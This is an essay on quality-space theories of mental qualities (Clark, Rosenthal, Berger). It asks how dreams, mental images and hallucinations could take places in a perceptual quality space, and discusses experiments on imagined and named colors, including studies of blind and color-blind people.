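# Mental qualities in dreams, imagery and hallucination, and in generative models

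## What mental qualities are and how perception fixes them

Mental qualities are the properties by which sensory states resemble and differ from one another, such as the redness of seeing red or the sourness of tasting lemon. They are often said to be impossible to describe to anyone who has not experienced them. Quality-space theory tries to describe each quality by its position relative to the others, which is found by testing what a perceiver can tell apart. The theory primarily concerns perception, and its extension to dreams, mental images and hallucinations is much less settled.

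Suppose that Ana sees a ripe tomato next to some limes. An hour later she pictures the tomato, and that night she dreams of it. She would call all three experiences reddish, though the imagined one may be faint. We can readily explain what makes the first reddish: light from the tomato reaches her eyes and produces a state that lets her distinguish it from the limes. When she pictures the tomato or dreams of it, there is no tomato present to distinguish. Her image and her dream are internally generated states, which are sensory-like states that arise without a present stimulus of the kind they seem to present. Hallucinations are also internally generated states.

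Calling Ana's experience of the tomato "reddish" doesn't mean that anything in her head turns red. Clark (2000), in *A Theory of Sentience*, follows the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars in distinguishing red, a property of the tomato, from red*, a counterpart property of seeing the tomato that makes it look red. Red* has the same position in a pattern as red does, because red* is more like orange* than like green*, just as red is more like orange than like green. Mental qualities are the starred properties. Asking what makes a dream reddish therefore means asking what gives it red*, which leaves open whether anything red is nearby.

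Sellars and W. V. Quine both used quality spaces before the philosophers Austen Clark and David Rosenthal developed the idea into a theory. In *Sensory Qualities* (1993), Clark set out to explain qualitative facts in non-qualitative terms, using the methods of psychophysics, the experimental study of how sensation depends on stimuli. Rosenthal has developed his own version since 1991.

### Building a space one difference at a time

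A quality space orders mental qualities so that the distance between two of them represents how different they are. Rosenthal (2025), in *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, builds one from just noticeable differences (JNDs), the smallest differences between stimuli that a perceiver reliably detects. Two color samples are one JND apart for Ana if she can tell them apart but couldn't if they were physically any closer. Experimenters show her the pair many times and count the difference as reliably detected if she reports it on a fixed share of trials, sometimes half and sometimes more.

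To map the stimuli that Ana can discriminate, an experimenter starts with a single red sample. The experimenter changes its color by tiny physical steps in one direction until Ana just notices a difference, places the new sample next to the old one on the map, and repeats this from there. The experimenter then returns to the first sample and varies it in some other physical way, which may reveal new neighbors and so require another dimension. Eventually a change in some direction produces a stimulus that Ana cannot perceive at all, which marks an edge of the space.

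The premise is that Ana could not tell two samples apart if both produced the same mental quality in her. Every difference she can detect among the samples therefore requires a difference among her mental qualities, so a map of the samples is also a map of those qualities. The distance between two qualities is the number of just noticeable differences (JNDs) between the stimuli they let her distinguish. Rosenthal grants that JNDs vary in size, but replies that nobody has a better unit.

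Clark makes a similar inference in terms of information theory. Sensory states are an intermediate stage in a channel that runs from the sense organs to a response, so if they don't distinguish two inputs, no later stage can recover the difference. Clark models this reasoning on Thomas Young, who knew in 1801 that a mixture of three suitable lights can match the appearance of any colored light, and inferred from this that the retina has at least three kinds of color receptor. Strictly, the argument shows only that sensory states must have at least as much structure as the discriminations they support. They could have more, but Clark rules this out on grounds of parsimony.

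Building a space one JND at a time would take far too long, so researchers use multidimensional scaling instead. They collect many judgments of the form "this sample is more like that one than like the other", and a procedure then finds the arrangement of points that best fits the answers. As Thompson (1995) explains in a review of *Sensory Qualities*, scaling reveals how many dimensions a space has but not which dimensions they are. Identifying them requires looking at the nervous system. In color vision, one axis probably runs from red through gray to green, and another from yellow through gray to blue. Rosenthal accepts scaling for practical purposes but does not want the theory to rest on it. Some of the comparisons are difficult to make. Orange is plainly more like red than like green, but it is hard to know even how to think about whether red is more like turquoise or forest green.

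### Why matching is not sameness

Two samples match if the perceiver cannot tell them apart, but matching samples do not always present the same quality. Suppose Ana sees five patches that run from red toward orange, and she can distinguish patches two or more steps apart but not immediate neighbors.

| Patch | Patches it matches, itself included |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4 |
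| 4 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 5 | 4, 5 |

Patch 1 matches patch 2, and patch 2 matches patch 3, but Ana can tell patches 1 and 3 apart, so matching is not transitive. If matching patches always presented the same quality, patches 1 and 3 would also present the same quality, because sameness is transitive, and Ana could not tell them apart. Matching patches can therefore present different qualities.

Nelson Goodman, whose *The Structure of Appearance* influenced much of Clark's work, repaired this by counting two qualities as identical if and only if they match exactly the same qualities. With M for matching, x = y if and only if, for every z, Mxz holds just when Myz holds. Patches 1 and 2 fail the test because patch 3 matches patch 2 but not patch 1. No two rows of the table are alike, so the patches present five qualities, even though Ana finds no difference between any two neighbors. The repaired relation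 is transitive, because if x has the same matches as y, and y has the same matches as z, then x has the same matches as z. In Clark's version of the criterion, which Thompson reports as global indiscriminability, two stimuli present the same quality if there is no third stimulus that a perceiver can discriminate from just one of them.

Because matching is not transitive, we can use it to order the patches. Patch 2 matches both 1 and 3, which do not match each other, so patch 2 belongs between them. By repeating this step, we can recover the whole row from Ana's yes-or-no answers, without asking her how similar any two patches look.

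But the criterion's results depend on which samples are available for comparison. Without patch 3, the rows for patches 1 and 2 would be the same, and the criterion would count two qualities as one. Clark accepts a similar point, that any actual quality space orders only the qualities presented by a particular range of samples. Small patches under laboratory conditions give a space with three dimensions (hue, saturation and brightness). That space does not include brown, because a thing looks brown only against a brighter surround. Thompson takes the point further than Clark would like. People judge colors in relation to their surroundings, so every quality space is an abstraction from perception in some setting, and different settings may yield different spaces.

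Goodman also noticed that JNDs can be asymmetric, so that one sample is just noticeably different from a second but the second is not just noticeably different from the first. Suppose q lies between p and r and matches p but not r, and p and r do not match each other. The nearest sample to p that looks different from it is r, but the nearest sample to r that looks different from it is q. Rosenthal regards such cases as ordinary irregularities of very fine measurement. Lee (2021), in *Modeling Mental Qualities*, had argued that points cannot represent imprecise qualities, such as that of seeing something at the edge of vision as red but as no particular shade of red. Rosenthal adapts Lee's proposal and assigns qualities to small regions, which may overlap, instead of points. He accepts that the identities of qualities are statistical rather than sharp, as they are under Goodman's criterion.

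### How close the tie to stimuli is

Rosenthal's central claim is that a mental quality gets its identity from its perceptual role, the part a state plays in enabling a creature to discriminate among present stimuli. The quality in a perception of red is the mental property that enables one to pick out red things. His reason for defining qualities this way is practical. An experimenter can control which stimulus a subject sees and show it to her again, but no one has that sort of control over her qualities, and her introspective reports about them can be checked only against what she can discriminate. Introspection is also less reliable. Rosenthal cites two color-matching experiments in which people who matched how colors appeared to them were slower and less accurate than people who matched the colors of the objects themselves.

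Clark does not go so far. He too uses discriminations among stimuli to find the order of qualities, but in defining a quality he would "mention no stimuli". When people choose the chip that is neither bluish nor yellowish from an array of greenish ones, each person reliably picks the same chip again, but different people pick different chips, and one person's pure green may look bluish to another. So no single stimulus looks pure green to everyone, although everyone sees some stimulus as pure green. People share the pattern of similarities among the colours, and Clark uses that pattern to define each one. Orange, for example, is the quality midway between red and yellow, and more like either than like turquoise. He would define red, yellow and turquoise in the same way.

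Rosenthal can accommodate variation between people because his test applies to one individual at a time. He objects that Clark's approach makes every quality depend on its relations to all the others, whereas just-noticeable differences (JNDs) relate a quality only to its closest neighbors. This difference seems smaller than he suggests, because a chain of close neighbors soon links each quality to all the others.

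The table of five patches shows a more serious difference. If patch 1 is swapped with 5 and patch 2 with 4, the pattern of matches stays the same, so the pattern alone doesn't distinguish the red end from the orange end. The labels do, and they stand for stimuli. Rosenthal holds that the two halves of a space with this kind of symmetry would represent the same qualities twice, so the space would in effect fold in on itself. Clark therefore needs the full space of colors to be asymmetrical enough for each place in it to have a unique description. An account that keeps the stimuli has a second way to distinguish the ends, but it makes qualities depend on something outside the perceiver.

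### Qualities without consciousness

If perceptual role fixes a mental quality, then consciousness does not, and a state could in principle have the quality without being conscious. Rosenthal, in *Qualities and Consciousness*, acknowledges that this contradicts the most widely accepted view, that consciousness is part of what a mental quality is. He cites cases in which people discriminate more than they are aware of. In experiments reported by Diana Raffman, participants judged slightly different colors to be identical, but their performance on a matching task reflected the difference. Arnaud Beauny and colleagues flashed images for less than a thousandth of a second. Participants could see that something had appeared but could not say what, yet when made to guess, they identified the images well above chance.

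These participants did consciously see something, so the results show most directly that a conscious state can have qualitative detail that the person is unaware of. Rosenthal goes further and holds that mental qualities can be wholly unconscious. His reason is that people also discriminate stimuli they deny seeing at all, as shown by forced guesses and priming (the effect of one stimulus on the response to a later one). An opponent can say that nonmental processing in the visual system accounts for this discrimination. Rosenthal replies that the same processing could then account for conscious discrimination too, which would leave conscious qualities with nothing to explain. This is a fair challenge, but it assumes that both kinds of discrimination have the same explanation, which the opponent may not accept. Some philosophers, including Ian Phillips, deny that unconscious perception occurs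 at all.

Rosenthal explains what makes a state conscious with a second theory, independent of his theory of mental qualities. Rosenthal (2026), in *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, starts from the observation that no one counts a state as conscious if the person is wholly unaware of being in it. On the higher-order thought theory, that awareness consists in having a higher-order thought, which is a thought that one is in a certain mental state. Ana's seeing of the tomato has red* because of its place in her quality space, and it is conscious because she also has a thought that she is seeing something red. She will not usually notice this thought, since it would itself be conscious only if she had a further thought about it. If her seeing has red* but she lacks the thought, she sees the tomato unconsciously. The thought may also misdescribe the state it is about, and critics such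 as Ned Block object that on this theory a person could even have the thought when there is no such state. The theory has many other opponents, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* makes clear that it is deeply controversial whether any account of this functional kind can explain what experience is like. Quality-space theory does not depend on the outcome of this dispute, because one can combine it with another theory of consciousness.

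### The problem of the missing stimulus

Now go back to Ana's dream. The following claims all have something going for them, and they cannot all be true.

1. A state has a mental quality only through its part in discriminating present stimuli.
2. Dreams, mental images and hallucinations discriminate no present stimulus.
3. Dreams, mental images and hallucinations have mental qualities.

Claim 2 is the hardest to give up. A sleeper may well hear an alarm clock and work the sound into a dream, but the redness of a tomato in Ana's dream does not help her sort anything in her bedroom.

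The support for claim 3 is that these states seem to have mental qualities, which doesn't establish that they do. Rosenthal's own account of appearances leaves some room for a state to seem to have a quality it lacks. On his account, Ana's having a subjective appearance of red means that things seem to her as they do when she sees something red, and they can seem that way when she sees nothing red. One could then hold that her dream seems reddish but has no red* in it. That would be a surprising claim about a dream, and it would need an argument to be believable.

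Clark would reject claim 1 as a definition, since he keeps stimuli out of definitions. He still has to explain how a dream gets its place in the quality space, because on his view the relations that order the qualities hold among classes of stimuli, and we do not discriminate the quality orange from the quality red. Rosenthal seems committed to something like claim 1, but he may not need it in so strict a form. He discusses an effect in which a gray banana produces a yellow quality in people who know what color bananas are. He does not see this as a problem, because a quality space catalogs the qualities a person can have and is not meant to predict which of them will occur on a given occasion. In the banana case, the person is at least seeing a banana. But if a state can have yellow* with nothing yellow in view, perhaps a dream can have red*, a quality in a space that perception has already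 fixed, provided that something determines the dream's place in that space.

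## How a state without a stimulus could have a place in the quality space

Quality-space theorists have written far more about perceiving than about imagining or dreaming. Rosenthal and Jacob Berger, who has developed the theory with him, clearly allow a state to have red* when nothing red is there, but they are less clear about what determines that state's place in the space.

### What the theorists say about absent stimuli

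Rosenthal's clearest example is the afterimage, the patch of color that people seem to see after staring at something bright. In *Rosenthal on Mental Qualities*, Byrne quotes a 1999 article in which Rosenthal calls afterimages "obvious cases of hallucinations". On Byrne's reading, Rosenthal thinks someone with a red afterimage is in a state with the mental quality red* while seeing nothing red. An afterimage is not much like a dream, though, because it comes from a stimulus that acted on the eye moments earlier. The tomato in Ana's dream has no such recent cause.

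Berger and Rosenthal (2025), in *Perception, Qualities, and Concepts*, count red*, the mental quality of red, as accurate if and only if it results from an instance of perceptible red. An inaccurate quality is still a quality, so they are committed more generally to the possibility of red* without red. Berger and Brown, in *Rosenthal's Representationalism*, give a slightly different condition, that red* is accurate only if red is present. Suppose Ana hallucinates a tomato exactly where a real one sits behind a screen. Her red* meets the second condition but not the first, because red is present but did not cause her state. The difference hardly matters for borrowing, since on both conditions her state must have red* for that quality to be accurate or inaccurate.

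Berger and Brown can call a deliberate image inaccurate without implying that the person forming it has made a mistake, because they follow Rosenthal in denying that mental qualities involve any attitude, such as asserting or doubting. Red* can represent red when there is none, but it cannot represent red as absent. Ana makes no mistake when she pictures a tomato at her desk, and if she did, the mistake would lie in what she believed about her surroundings.

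Berger and Rosenthal also make one remark about imagery itself, concerning an experiment by Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler. Participants judged whether two drawings showed the same object turned to different angles, and they took longer when the angle between the drawings was larger. Some researchers infer that images have a picture-like format. Berger and Rosenthal find this uninformative and attribute the differences in timing to "imagined rotation of mental qualities", since on their view there are mental qualities of shape, size and location as well as of color. This could mean that Ana's image really has qualities of shape, which change as she turns it, or that she only imagines having states with those qualities. She borrows something only on the first reading. The drawings also stay in front of the participants, so this is not a clear case of imagery without a stimulus.

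Clark could not adopt this explanation, because he denies that there are mental qualities of shape or location. As Rosenthal reports the argument, a tone with the same qualities could come from somewhere else, and nothing in how it sounds makes it a tone from this location. Rosenthal replies that this shows only that location is distinct from pitch, timbre and loudness. Ana's imagined tomato therefore needs a place in several spaces at once on Rosenthal's view, but only in the color space on Clark's, which also needs a separate account of where the tomato seems to be.

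We have to reconstruct what Clark's theory implies about the redness of a dream. His definitions don't mention stimuli, so a quality with the right relations would be orange* whatever caused it. But something has to make it true that a quality in Ana's dream lies between red* and yellow*, even if she doesn't compare it with anything while she sleeps.

Rosenthal has another option that does not need borrowing. Ana's dream could seem reddish simply because she has a higher-order thought about a state that she is not in. Berger and Brown compare this to ordinary hallucination: people can represent a mental quality that does not exist, just as they can represent a tomato that does not exist. The quality space would still have some use, because Rosenthal thinks that we are aware of a quality by its location relative to others. But Ana would only be thinking of a place in the space, and no state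 of hers would occupy it. Borrowing is meant for the case in which she does have a sensory state with red*.

### Four rules for borrowing a place

Under Berger's definition of what a mental quality represents, which he calls quality-space semantics, a state represents a shade if and only if its location in the space of perceptual states corresponds to the shade's location in the space of shades. A state at the location for red therefore represents red, whether or not anything red is present. But the definition applies only to a state that already has a location. When Ana sees a tomato, the discriminations she can make supply that location, but something else must supply it when she dreams of one.

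The four rules below are reconstructions, although parts of them have a basis in what the theorists write.

| Rule | Ana's dream has red* if | What an investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Same type | it is a state of the type that red things normally cause in her | a way to sort her states into types |
| Judged similarity | she judges its color to be like that of red things she sees | her comparisons between dreamed and seen colors |
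| Shared code | it has the neural or computational code that she has when she sees red | recordings of both states and a method of comparing them |
| Counterfactual | it would help her to discriminate red things if some were present | a way to find out what would happen |

The same-type rule is closest to Rosenthal's usual descriptions. Byrne quotes him as saying that the quality of red occurs when someone consciously sees something red in suitably standard conditions. A state of the same type could then have that quality in other conditions. The rule would make dreams as finely detailed as perception, because a state of the type that crimson causes would have crimson* rather than just some sort of red*. It also covers the case of the gray banana that produces yellow*.

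But an image may not be a state of a type that stimuli cause. The philosophical paper *Mental Imagery* sets out three alternatives to grouping images with perception. Images might belong with beliefs and desires, with mere sensations such as pains and afterimages, or in a category of their own. If they are like beliefs, the rule seems to give them no mental qualities. They might still have them, since things of different broad kinds can share a specific property, as a photograph and a painting can share a color. But the phrase "same type" does not then specify which property matters.

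The judged-similarity rule at least lets us use comparisons that people already make. Byrne points out that someone can say an afterimage on the left is exactly the same shade of red as a tomato on the right. He uses the example against Rosenthal, who thinks "red" has one meaning for physical things and another for experiences. If it did, Byrne argues, the comparison would sound as strange as calling both a person and a diet healthy. He concludes that people who talk about their afterimages are talking about the colored patch they seem to see, not about an experience.

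A defender of borrowing can accept this. Rosenthal already moves from the colors of samples to the qualities of the states that distinguish those samples, and one could make a similar move from the color of a tomato that only seems to be there. The second move is weaker because an experimenter can show that Ana is wrong about whether two real samples differ, but can't examine samples she only imagines.

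Rosenthal himself gives reasons for caution. He wants reports checked against discrimination, but with an image there is only the report. Comparing an imagined or dreamed shade with a real one is also difficult. Rosenthal notes that two very close hues may look identical when seen one after the other but different when seen together. Ana can perhaps picture a shade next to a real sample, but a dreamer usually has to wait until morning and compare from memory.

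He also thinks awareness of a quality can be badly wrong. John Grimes switched displays while viewers' eyes were jumping, when almost no input from the retina reaches the visual cortex. In one case, 18 percent of viewers missed a conspicuous change from green to red in the center of the display. In a replication by Brian Odegaard and colleagues, including Rosenthal, some participants who missed a change reported that they were still seeing the earlier item. Rosenthal concludes that viewers can have red* while it seems to them that they see green. He assumes that input from a red item was enough to give them red*, which someone who ties qualities to appearance would not grant. But if he is right, Ana's judgment that her dream was red can be evidence that the dream had red*, but it cannot be what gave the dream that quality.

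The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* says that some people report no experience at all when they close their eyes and visualize an apple. The judged-similarity rule assigns them no imagined quality, since they report nothing to judge, and this may be correct. But on Rosenthal's view they could have states with color qualities without being aware of them, and we could not tell this from their reports.

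The shared-code rule does not depend on reports, so researchers could apply it to someone who is asleep. In a method called cross-decoding, they would record Ana's brain activity while she looks at colors, train a classifier to tell the colors apart, and then test it on recordings made while she imagines or dreams. This yields a best guess at a color and a success rate. Researchers need to compare that rate with chance, because a classifier that has to choose a color will return one for any recording.

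Success would not show what the two states share. Much activity that varies with color has nothing to do with mental qualities. Berger and Brown mention the retina, which detects edges without having anything we would want to call a mental representation. A classifier might instead pick up the concept of red. Berger and Rosenthal think that people nearly always conceptualize even a plain red patch as they see it, so recordings of Ana looking at red would contain traces of the concept as well as the quality.

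Quality-space theory suggests a way to choose between candidate codes. If a code separates metamers, which are physically different lights or surfaces that look the same to Ana, it tracks the stimulus too closely. If it fails to separate crimson from scarlet, which she can tell apart, it is too coarse and may reflect only the word "red". The right code would separate every pair of samples she can tell apart and no others. Some evidence suggests that the visual system groups colors this way even outside awareness. In an experiment by Liam Norman and colleagues, which Rosenthal discusses, participants were shown a colored stimulus that a second stimulus hid from awareness. The hidden stimulus affected responses to the second one when their surface colors matched, but not when only the light they reflected matched.

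The counterfactual rule is attractive because it keeps mental qualities tied to discrimination. Red* enables Ana to pick out red things, and we can think of this as a capacity she has even when there is nothing red to pick out.

Suppose we held a tomato in front of Ana while she pictured one. She would see it, and her seeing would let her tell it from the limes. Her image would contribute nothing and might even distract her. If we held the tomato in front of her while she dreamed, she would not see it because her eyes would be shut. To avoid these results, we would have to ask what her state would do if a red thing had caused it. But the answer depends on whether it is the type of state that red things cause, which returns us to the same-type rule. A key fits a lock because of its shape, which a locksmith can measure without the lock. An advocate of the counterfactual rule needs something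 in the dream that corresponds to the key's shape, and a shared code is the obvious candidate.

### Can we classify a dream without presupposing its quality?

One objection to the same-type rule is that it is circular. Suppose Ana's dream has red* because it is the same type of state as seeing red. We then need to explain what makes the two states the same type. If it is that both have red*, the rule explains nothing. If it is that both seem the same to Ana, then the quality depends on how things seem, which Rosenthal designed his theory to avoid.

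The best reply is to classify the states by a property we can identify without mentioning how they seem.

1. Map the shades that Ana can discriminate when she is awake.
2. Find a property of her visual states that varies with a shade's position on the map, and that stays the same when the lighting, the object or her name for the color changes. Call the value of this property for tomato red "N-red".
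3. Record her brain activity while she dreams, and look for N-red.
4. If N-red occurs, assign red* to the dream.

The first three steps don't involve the quality of the dream, so the procedure isn't circular. The fourth step requires the extra premise that N-red comes with red* whatever caused it.

Whether the premise is true depends on what "red*" refers to. If red* is the property that enables people to discriminate red things, it can occur when there is nothing red to discriminate, just as arsenic is a poison because of what it does to people who swallow it but is still arsenic when nobody does. If having red* consists in actually helping to discriminate red things, a dream cannot have it. Rosenthal's wording suggests the first reading, since he describes the quality as the mental property that enables people to pick out red things. On that reading, its role in perception makes the quality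 the one it is, but a particular state can have the quality without helping anyone to perceive. The claim that a state has a mental quality *only* through its part in discriminating present stimuli is then too strong, and Ana's dream can have red*.

The gray banana gives the premise some support from within perception. If N-yellow occurs when Ana sees the banana as yellowish, then N-yellow accompanies yellow* even when the stimulus is gray. Extending this to a dream, where there is no banana, is a large step, and philosophers who think that seeing red partly consists in a relation to something red will reject it.

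Identifying red* with N-red could also exclude red* from dreams that seem to have it. Suppose Ana's brain uses one code for the colors she sees and a different one, with the same structure, for the colors in her dreams. N-red would never occur in her sleep, so we would have to deny that her dreams have red*, even if she woke every morning describing vivid red tomatoes. A defender could instead identify red* with whatever state occupies the right position in a set of states with the right structure. We would then need a way to find a state's position without using stimuli to label the structure.

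### Placing one imagined shade

The simplest way to place a state without a stimulus in the quality space is to compare it with real samples. In an invented example, Ana imagines a shade somewhere on the row from red to orange, and an experimenter shows her two samples, one at 0 on the row and the other 10 JNDs away. She judges her imagined shade to be 6 JNDs from the first sample and 4 from the second. The errors in her two judgments are independent, and each has a standard deviation (typical size) of 2 JNDs.

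- Estimate from the sample at 0: 0 + 6 = 6
- Estimate from the sample at 10: 10 − 4 = 6
- Average of the two estimates: (6 + 6) / 2 = 6
- Error of the average: √(2² + 2²) / 2 = √2, or about 1.4

The imagined shade is therefore at about 6, give or take 1.4 JNDs. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 95 percent of intervals constructed this way would contain the true position. Here the interval runs from about 3 to 9, which is more than half of the row. Ana would have to make sixteen independent judgments to bring the error down to half a JND, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of judgments.

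We can also check the two judgments against each other. Suppose she had said 9 and 7. The estimates would then be 9 and 3, which differ by 6, while two such estimates typically differ by only about 2.8. She may have judged badly, or her imagined shade may not lie on the row, perhaps because it is a paler or darker color. If we treat the space as a flat plane, there are two points at those distances from the samples, about 6 JNDs off the row on opposite sides. We could tell which point is right by using a third sample off the row. In a space with hue, saturation and brightness, we would need four samples that do not all lie in one plane.

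The estimates can agree and still be wrong. Suppose Ana's shade is really at 6, but she consistently judges it to be 2 JNDs closer to red. She will say 4 and 6, both estimates will be 4, and more judgments of the same kind will only make us more confident in the wrong answer. But the answer is wrong only if the image has a position apart from her judgments. If her judgments *define* the position, the image is at 4 and she has made no error. An advocate of judged similarity who wants to speak of measurement error therefore needs one of the other rules to specify what Ana is measuring.

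### Why comparisons among images are not enough

Suppose the experimenter takes the samples away and asks Ana to compare imagined shades only with one another. She pictures three, A, B and C, and judges that A is 3 JNDs from B, B is 4 from C, and A is 7 from C. B must lie between the other two, but all of the following arrangements fit her answers.

| Arrangement | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 4 | 8 |
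| Shifted by 2 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Reflected about the middle of the row | 9 | 6 | 2 |

In the original arrangement A is nearly red, and in the reflected one it is nearly orange. Adding the same number *t* to every position leaves the distances unchanged, because |(x + *t*) − (y + *t*)| = |x − y|. So does subtracting every position from a fixed number *c*, because |(*c* − x) − (*c* − y)| = |x − y|. In more than one dimension, rotating the arrangement also preserves the distances. So if people compare only imagined colors, researchers can learn whether imagery keeps the order of perceived colors, but not which perceived color a given image has.

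Anchors remove the ambiguity. An anchor is a comparison or shared code that ties an image to a place in the perceptual space. If Ana matches A to a real sample at 1, the arrangement can no longer shift, but B could still be at 4 or, if the row continues beyond red, at −2. If she also matches B to a sample at 4, all the positions are fixed, including that of C, which she hasn't compared with any sample. In a three-dimensional color space, she would need to match four imagined shades.

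The row from red to orange is perfectly regular in this example, but Clark and Rosenthal both think that the full space of colors is not. Rosenthal holds that the quality space of every known sense lacks an axis of symmetry. If Ana compared enough imagined colors with one another, there might be only one way to match them to the colors she sees while preserving the relations among them. She would then need no anchor for any individual shade. This would fit Clark's view that qualities with the same relations are the same qualities. The method is less useful for a dream that contains three or four colors, and errors of 2 JNDs in the judgments could easily hide the irregularities it relies on.

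A good fit would also leave open whether imagined and seen colors belong to one space or to two spaces of the same shape. On Rosenthal's test, qualities belong to a single sense only if a chain of JNDs connects them. Such a chain connects red to green but not to the smell of coffee. Suppose we extend this test to imagery, and Ana can always tell an imagined red from a seen one, however close their hues. Then no chain would connect them, and imagined colors would seem to form their own space. The extension is not strictly legitimate, since JNDs are differences between stimuli and nobody can make an image physically closer to a sample. A defender of borrowing can also reply that an imagined red differs from a seen one in vividness and not in color, as two notes can differ in loudness but have the same pitch. But this reply assumes that we can compare the two in color, which a direct anchor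 would give us some reason to believe.

### A point or a region

Even with good anchors, the error in Ana's judgments could have several sources. Her image may have an exact shade that she judges poorly. It may have an exact shade that changes each time she forms the image. Or it may have no exact shade and instead occupy a whole range, such as 4 to 8.

An experimenter could partly distinguish these possibilities. If the image changes, and Ana compares each image with both samples before forming a new one, the estimates from the two samples should rise and fall together. Averaging them would then reduce the error less than the earlier calculation suggests. Each judgment has a variance of 4, the square of its error. If half of this comes from changes in the image and half from noise in her judgments, the average has a variance of 2 + 2/2 = 3 and an error of about 1.7 instead of 1.4. If the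 image has a fixed and exact shade, she should favor samples near 6, and more trials should narrow the estimate. If it occupies a region, she might accept every sample from 4 to 8 equally often, however many trials she completes. But a region could have a center that counts for more than its edges, which would look much like an exact shade with noisy judgments.

Quality-space theory can accommodate any of these results, because Rosenthal already assigns imprecise qualities to regions. He measures a quality's precision in its perceptual role by how finely it lets someone discriminate stimuli. The most precise quality singles out one set of stimuli that the perceiver can't tell apart, and a less precise one covers several such sets. An image currently singles out no stimuli, so we can't apply the measure directly. With the shared-code rule, we could count the seen shades compatible with the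 image's code. If there were five, the image would occupy a region five shades wide.

An imprecise quality is different from a coarse awareness of a quality. Berger and Brown point out that someone can be aware of the same perception as a seeing of red or as a seeing of crimson, and that on Rosenthal's theory this changes what the experience is like. Ana's image could therefore have crimson* while she is aware of it only as red. In perception, a matching task can reveal such detail. With an image, researchers would need indirect evidence, such as Ana responding faster to a crimson sample than to a scarlet one after picturing something she can describe only as "red".

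Without evidence of that sort, it seems better to assign the image a region of the quality space no narrower than her judgments or the shared code support. A region is enough for the image to have a mental quality. An imagined tomato may be no more specific in color than something seen at the edge of vision.

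## Whether mental imagery keeps the order of perceived qualities

If Ana's mental images borrow their qualities from perception, the colors she imagines should be related to one another much as the colors she sees are. Imagined crimson should be closer to imagined scarlet than to imagined green, and imagined orange should lie between imagined red and imagined yellow. Finding this order would not tell us which perceived shade a given image has, since that also requires a known match between some imagined color and a perceived one. But a different order would be strong evidence against borrowing.

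Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman ran the classic test of this kind in 1970. They asked people to judge how similar 15 US states are in shape, both from the names alone and from outline drawings, and the two sets of judgments were much alike. They were looking for what they called a second-order isomorphism. An image of Colorado need not be rectangular, but it should be more like an image of Wyoming than like an image of Florida, because Colorado's shape is more like Wyoming's than Florida's.

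People who know that Colorado and Wyoming are both nearly rectangular can correctly judge that their shapes are similar without picturing either state. So the agreement could come from images or from stored facts.

### Colors judged by name

Color-blind people help separate these explanations, because they know color words but cannot see all the differences between the colors those words name. *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted* (Shepard and Cooper, 1992) describes an experiment in which people ranked all the pairs of nine hues by similarity. An earlier version of the experiment had 14 normally sighted, 11 color-blind and 6 blind participants. When people with any color vision were given only the color names, scaling their rankings produced the familiar color circle. When they were given actual colors, the normally sighted participants' rankings produced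 the same circle, but the color-blind participants' circle collapsed along the line from red to green.

The color-blind participants' judgments from names had more structure than their perception. If they had answered by forming images with qualities borrowed from perception, they should have judged red and green to be similar. Perhaps they relied on what they had learned from other people. If so, the normally sighted participants could have done the same, and the names test is weak evidence about imagery. Or perhaps the color-blind participants' images had qualities that their perception lacks, which would count more strongly against the view that imagery borrows its qualities. The first explanation is more plausible, because even a rod monochromat, a person whose eyes lack working color receptors, ranked the names roughly as the normally sighted did.

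The totally blind participants' rankings all fell outside the range of people with normal color vision, though they partly overlapped those of the color-blind. Marmor (1978), in *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics of Color Names*, had found a closer resemblance in a larger group. Her 48 college students read 36 pairs of color names, in type or braille, and ranked the pairs by how readily the two colors blend into each other. Each group's rankings gave a circular map of the colors, and the map for students blind from birth differed mainly in swapping gold with yellow and purple with violet.

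| Group (16 people each) | Variation that a two-dimensional map explains | Variation that one dimension explains | People whose own rankings fit their group's map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted | 79% | 55% | 16 |
| Blind from about age 15 | 72% | 48% | 15 |
| Blind from birth | 44% | 27% | 7 |

The last column gives the number of people for whom the map explains more than half of the variation in their rankings. This share varied widely among those blind from birth, and was only 8 percent for one of them. Still, several had a good grasp of color relations, which they said they had learned from conversations about things like rubies and sunsets, and from advice on how to dress. Five of them reported thinking of a rainbow or color wheel, but as a group they didn't produce a better circle than those who hadn't.

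Marmor also found that the answers of people with higher verbal intelligence fit their group's map better, and the correlation was stronger among the sighted (0.76) than among those blind from birth (0.65). Perhaps the sighted were also answering partly from verbal knowledge, although people who do well on verbal tests may just rank cards more carefully.

The students blind from birth knew the order of the colors, but in Marmor's view they lacked a connection between the color names and the things they apply to. If they suddenly gained sight, they could not point to the red things. The right order among someone's answers is therefore not enough to show that the person has color qualities at all.

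Language can also reproduce the order of much richer material. In *Representations in Vision and Language Converge in a Shared, Multidimensional Space*, participants arranged 100 photographs of natural scenes on a screen, placing similar ones closer together. In a separate session at least a week apart, they did the same with sentences describing the scenes, and the two sets of judgments largely agreed. The sentences told participants what was in each scene, which is enough to place two beaches close together, although reading the sentences may also have prompted images.

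### Images or tacit knowledge

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn thought most experiments on imagery had this weakness. In a 2002 article, *Mental Imagery*, he argued that people asked to imagine something try to simulate what they believe would happen if they saw it. Their answers then reflect tacit knowledge, which they may be unable to put into words.

He illustrates this with a box that emits short and long pulses. Two short pulses usually come before a single short one, except after a certain sequence of long and short pulses. An engineer could take the box apart without finding the reason, because the pulses are English words in Morse code and the pattern comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c". Similarly, imagined orange might lie between imagined red and imagined yellow only because Ana knows that orange looks intermediate between the two.

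People take longer to move their attention between distant points on an imagined map than between close ones, which some psychologists took as evidence that images are laid out in space. Pylyshyn tests such claims by asking whether the effect changes with what people believe or think their task is. In an entry for *The Oxford Companion to the Mind*, also called *Mental Imagery*, he reports that the effect disappears when experimenters don't ask participants to imagine scanning the map.

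This test is harder to apply to the order of colors. Ana can picture a tomato in any color she likes, but she probably can't picture an orange that is more like green than like red. The order may be built into her imagery, or she may just not know how such an orange would look. Pylyshyn suggests the second kind of explanation for why we cannot imagine a four-dimensional block.

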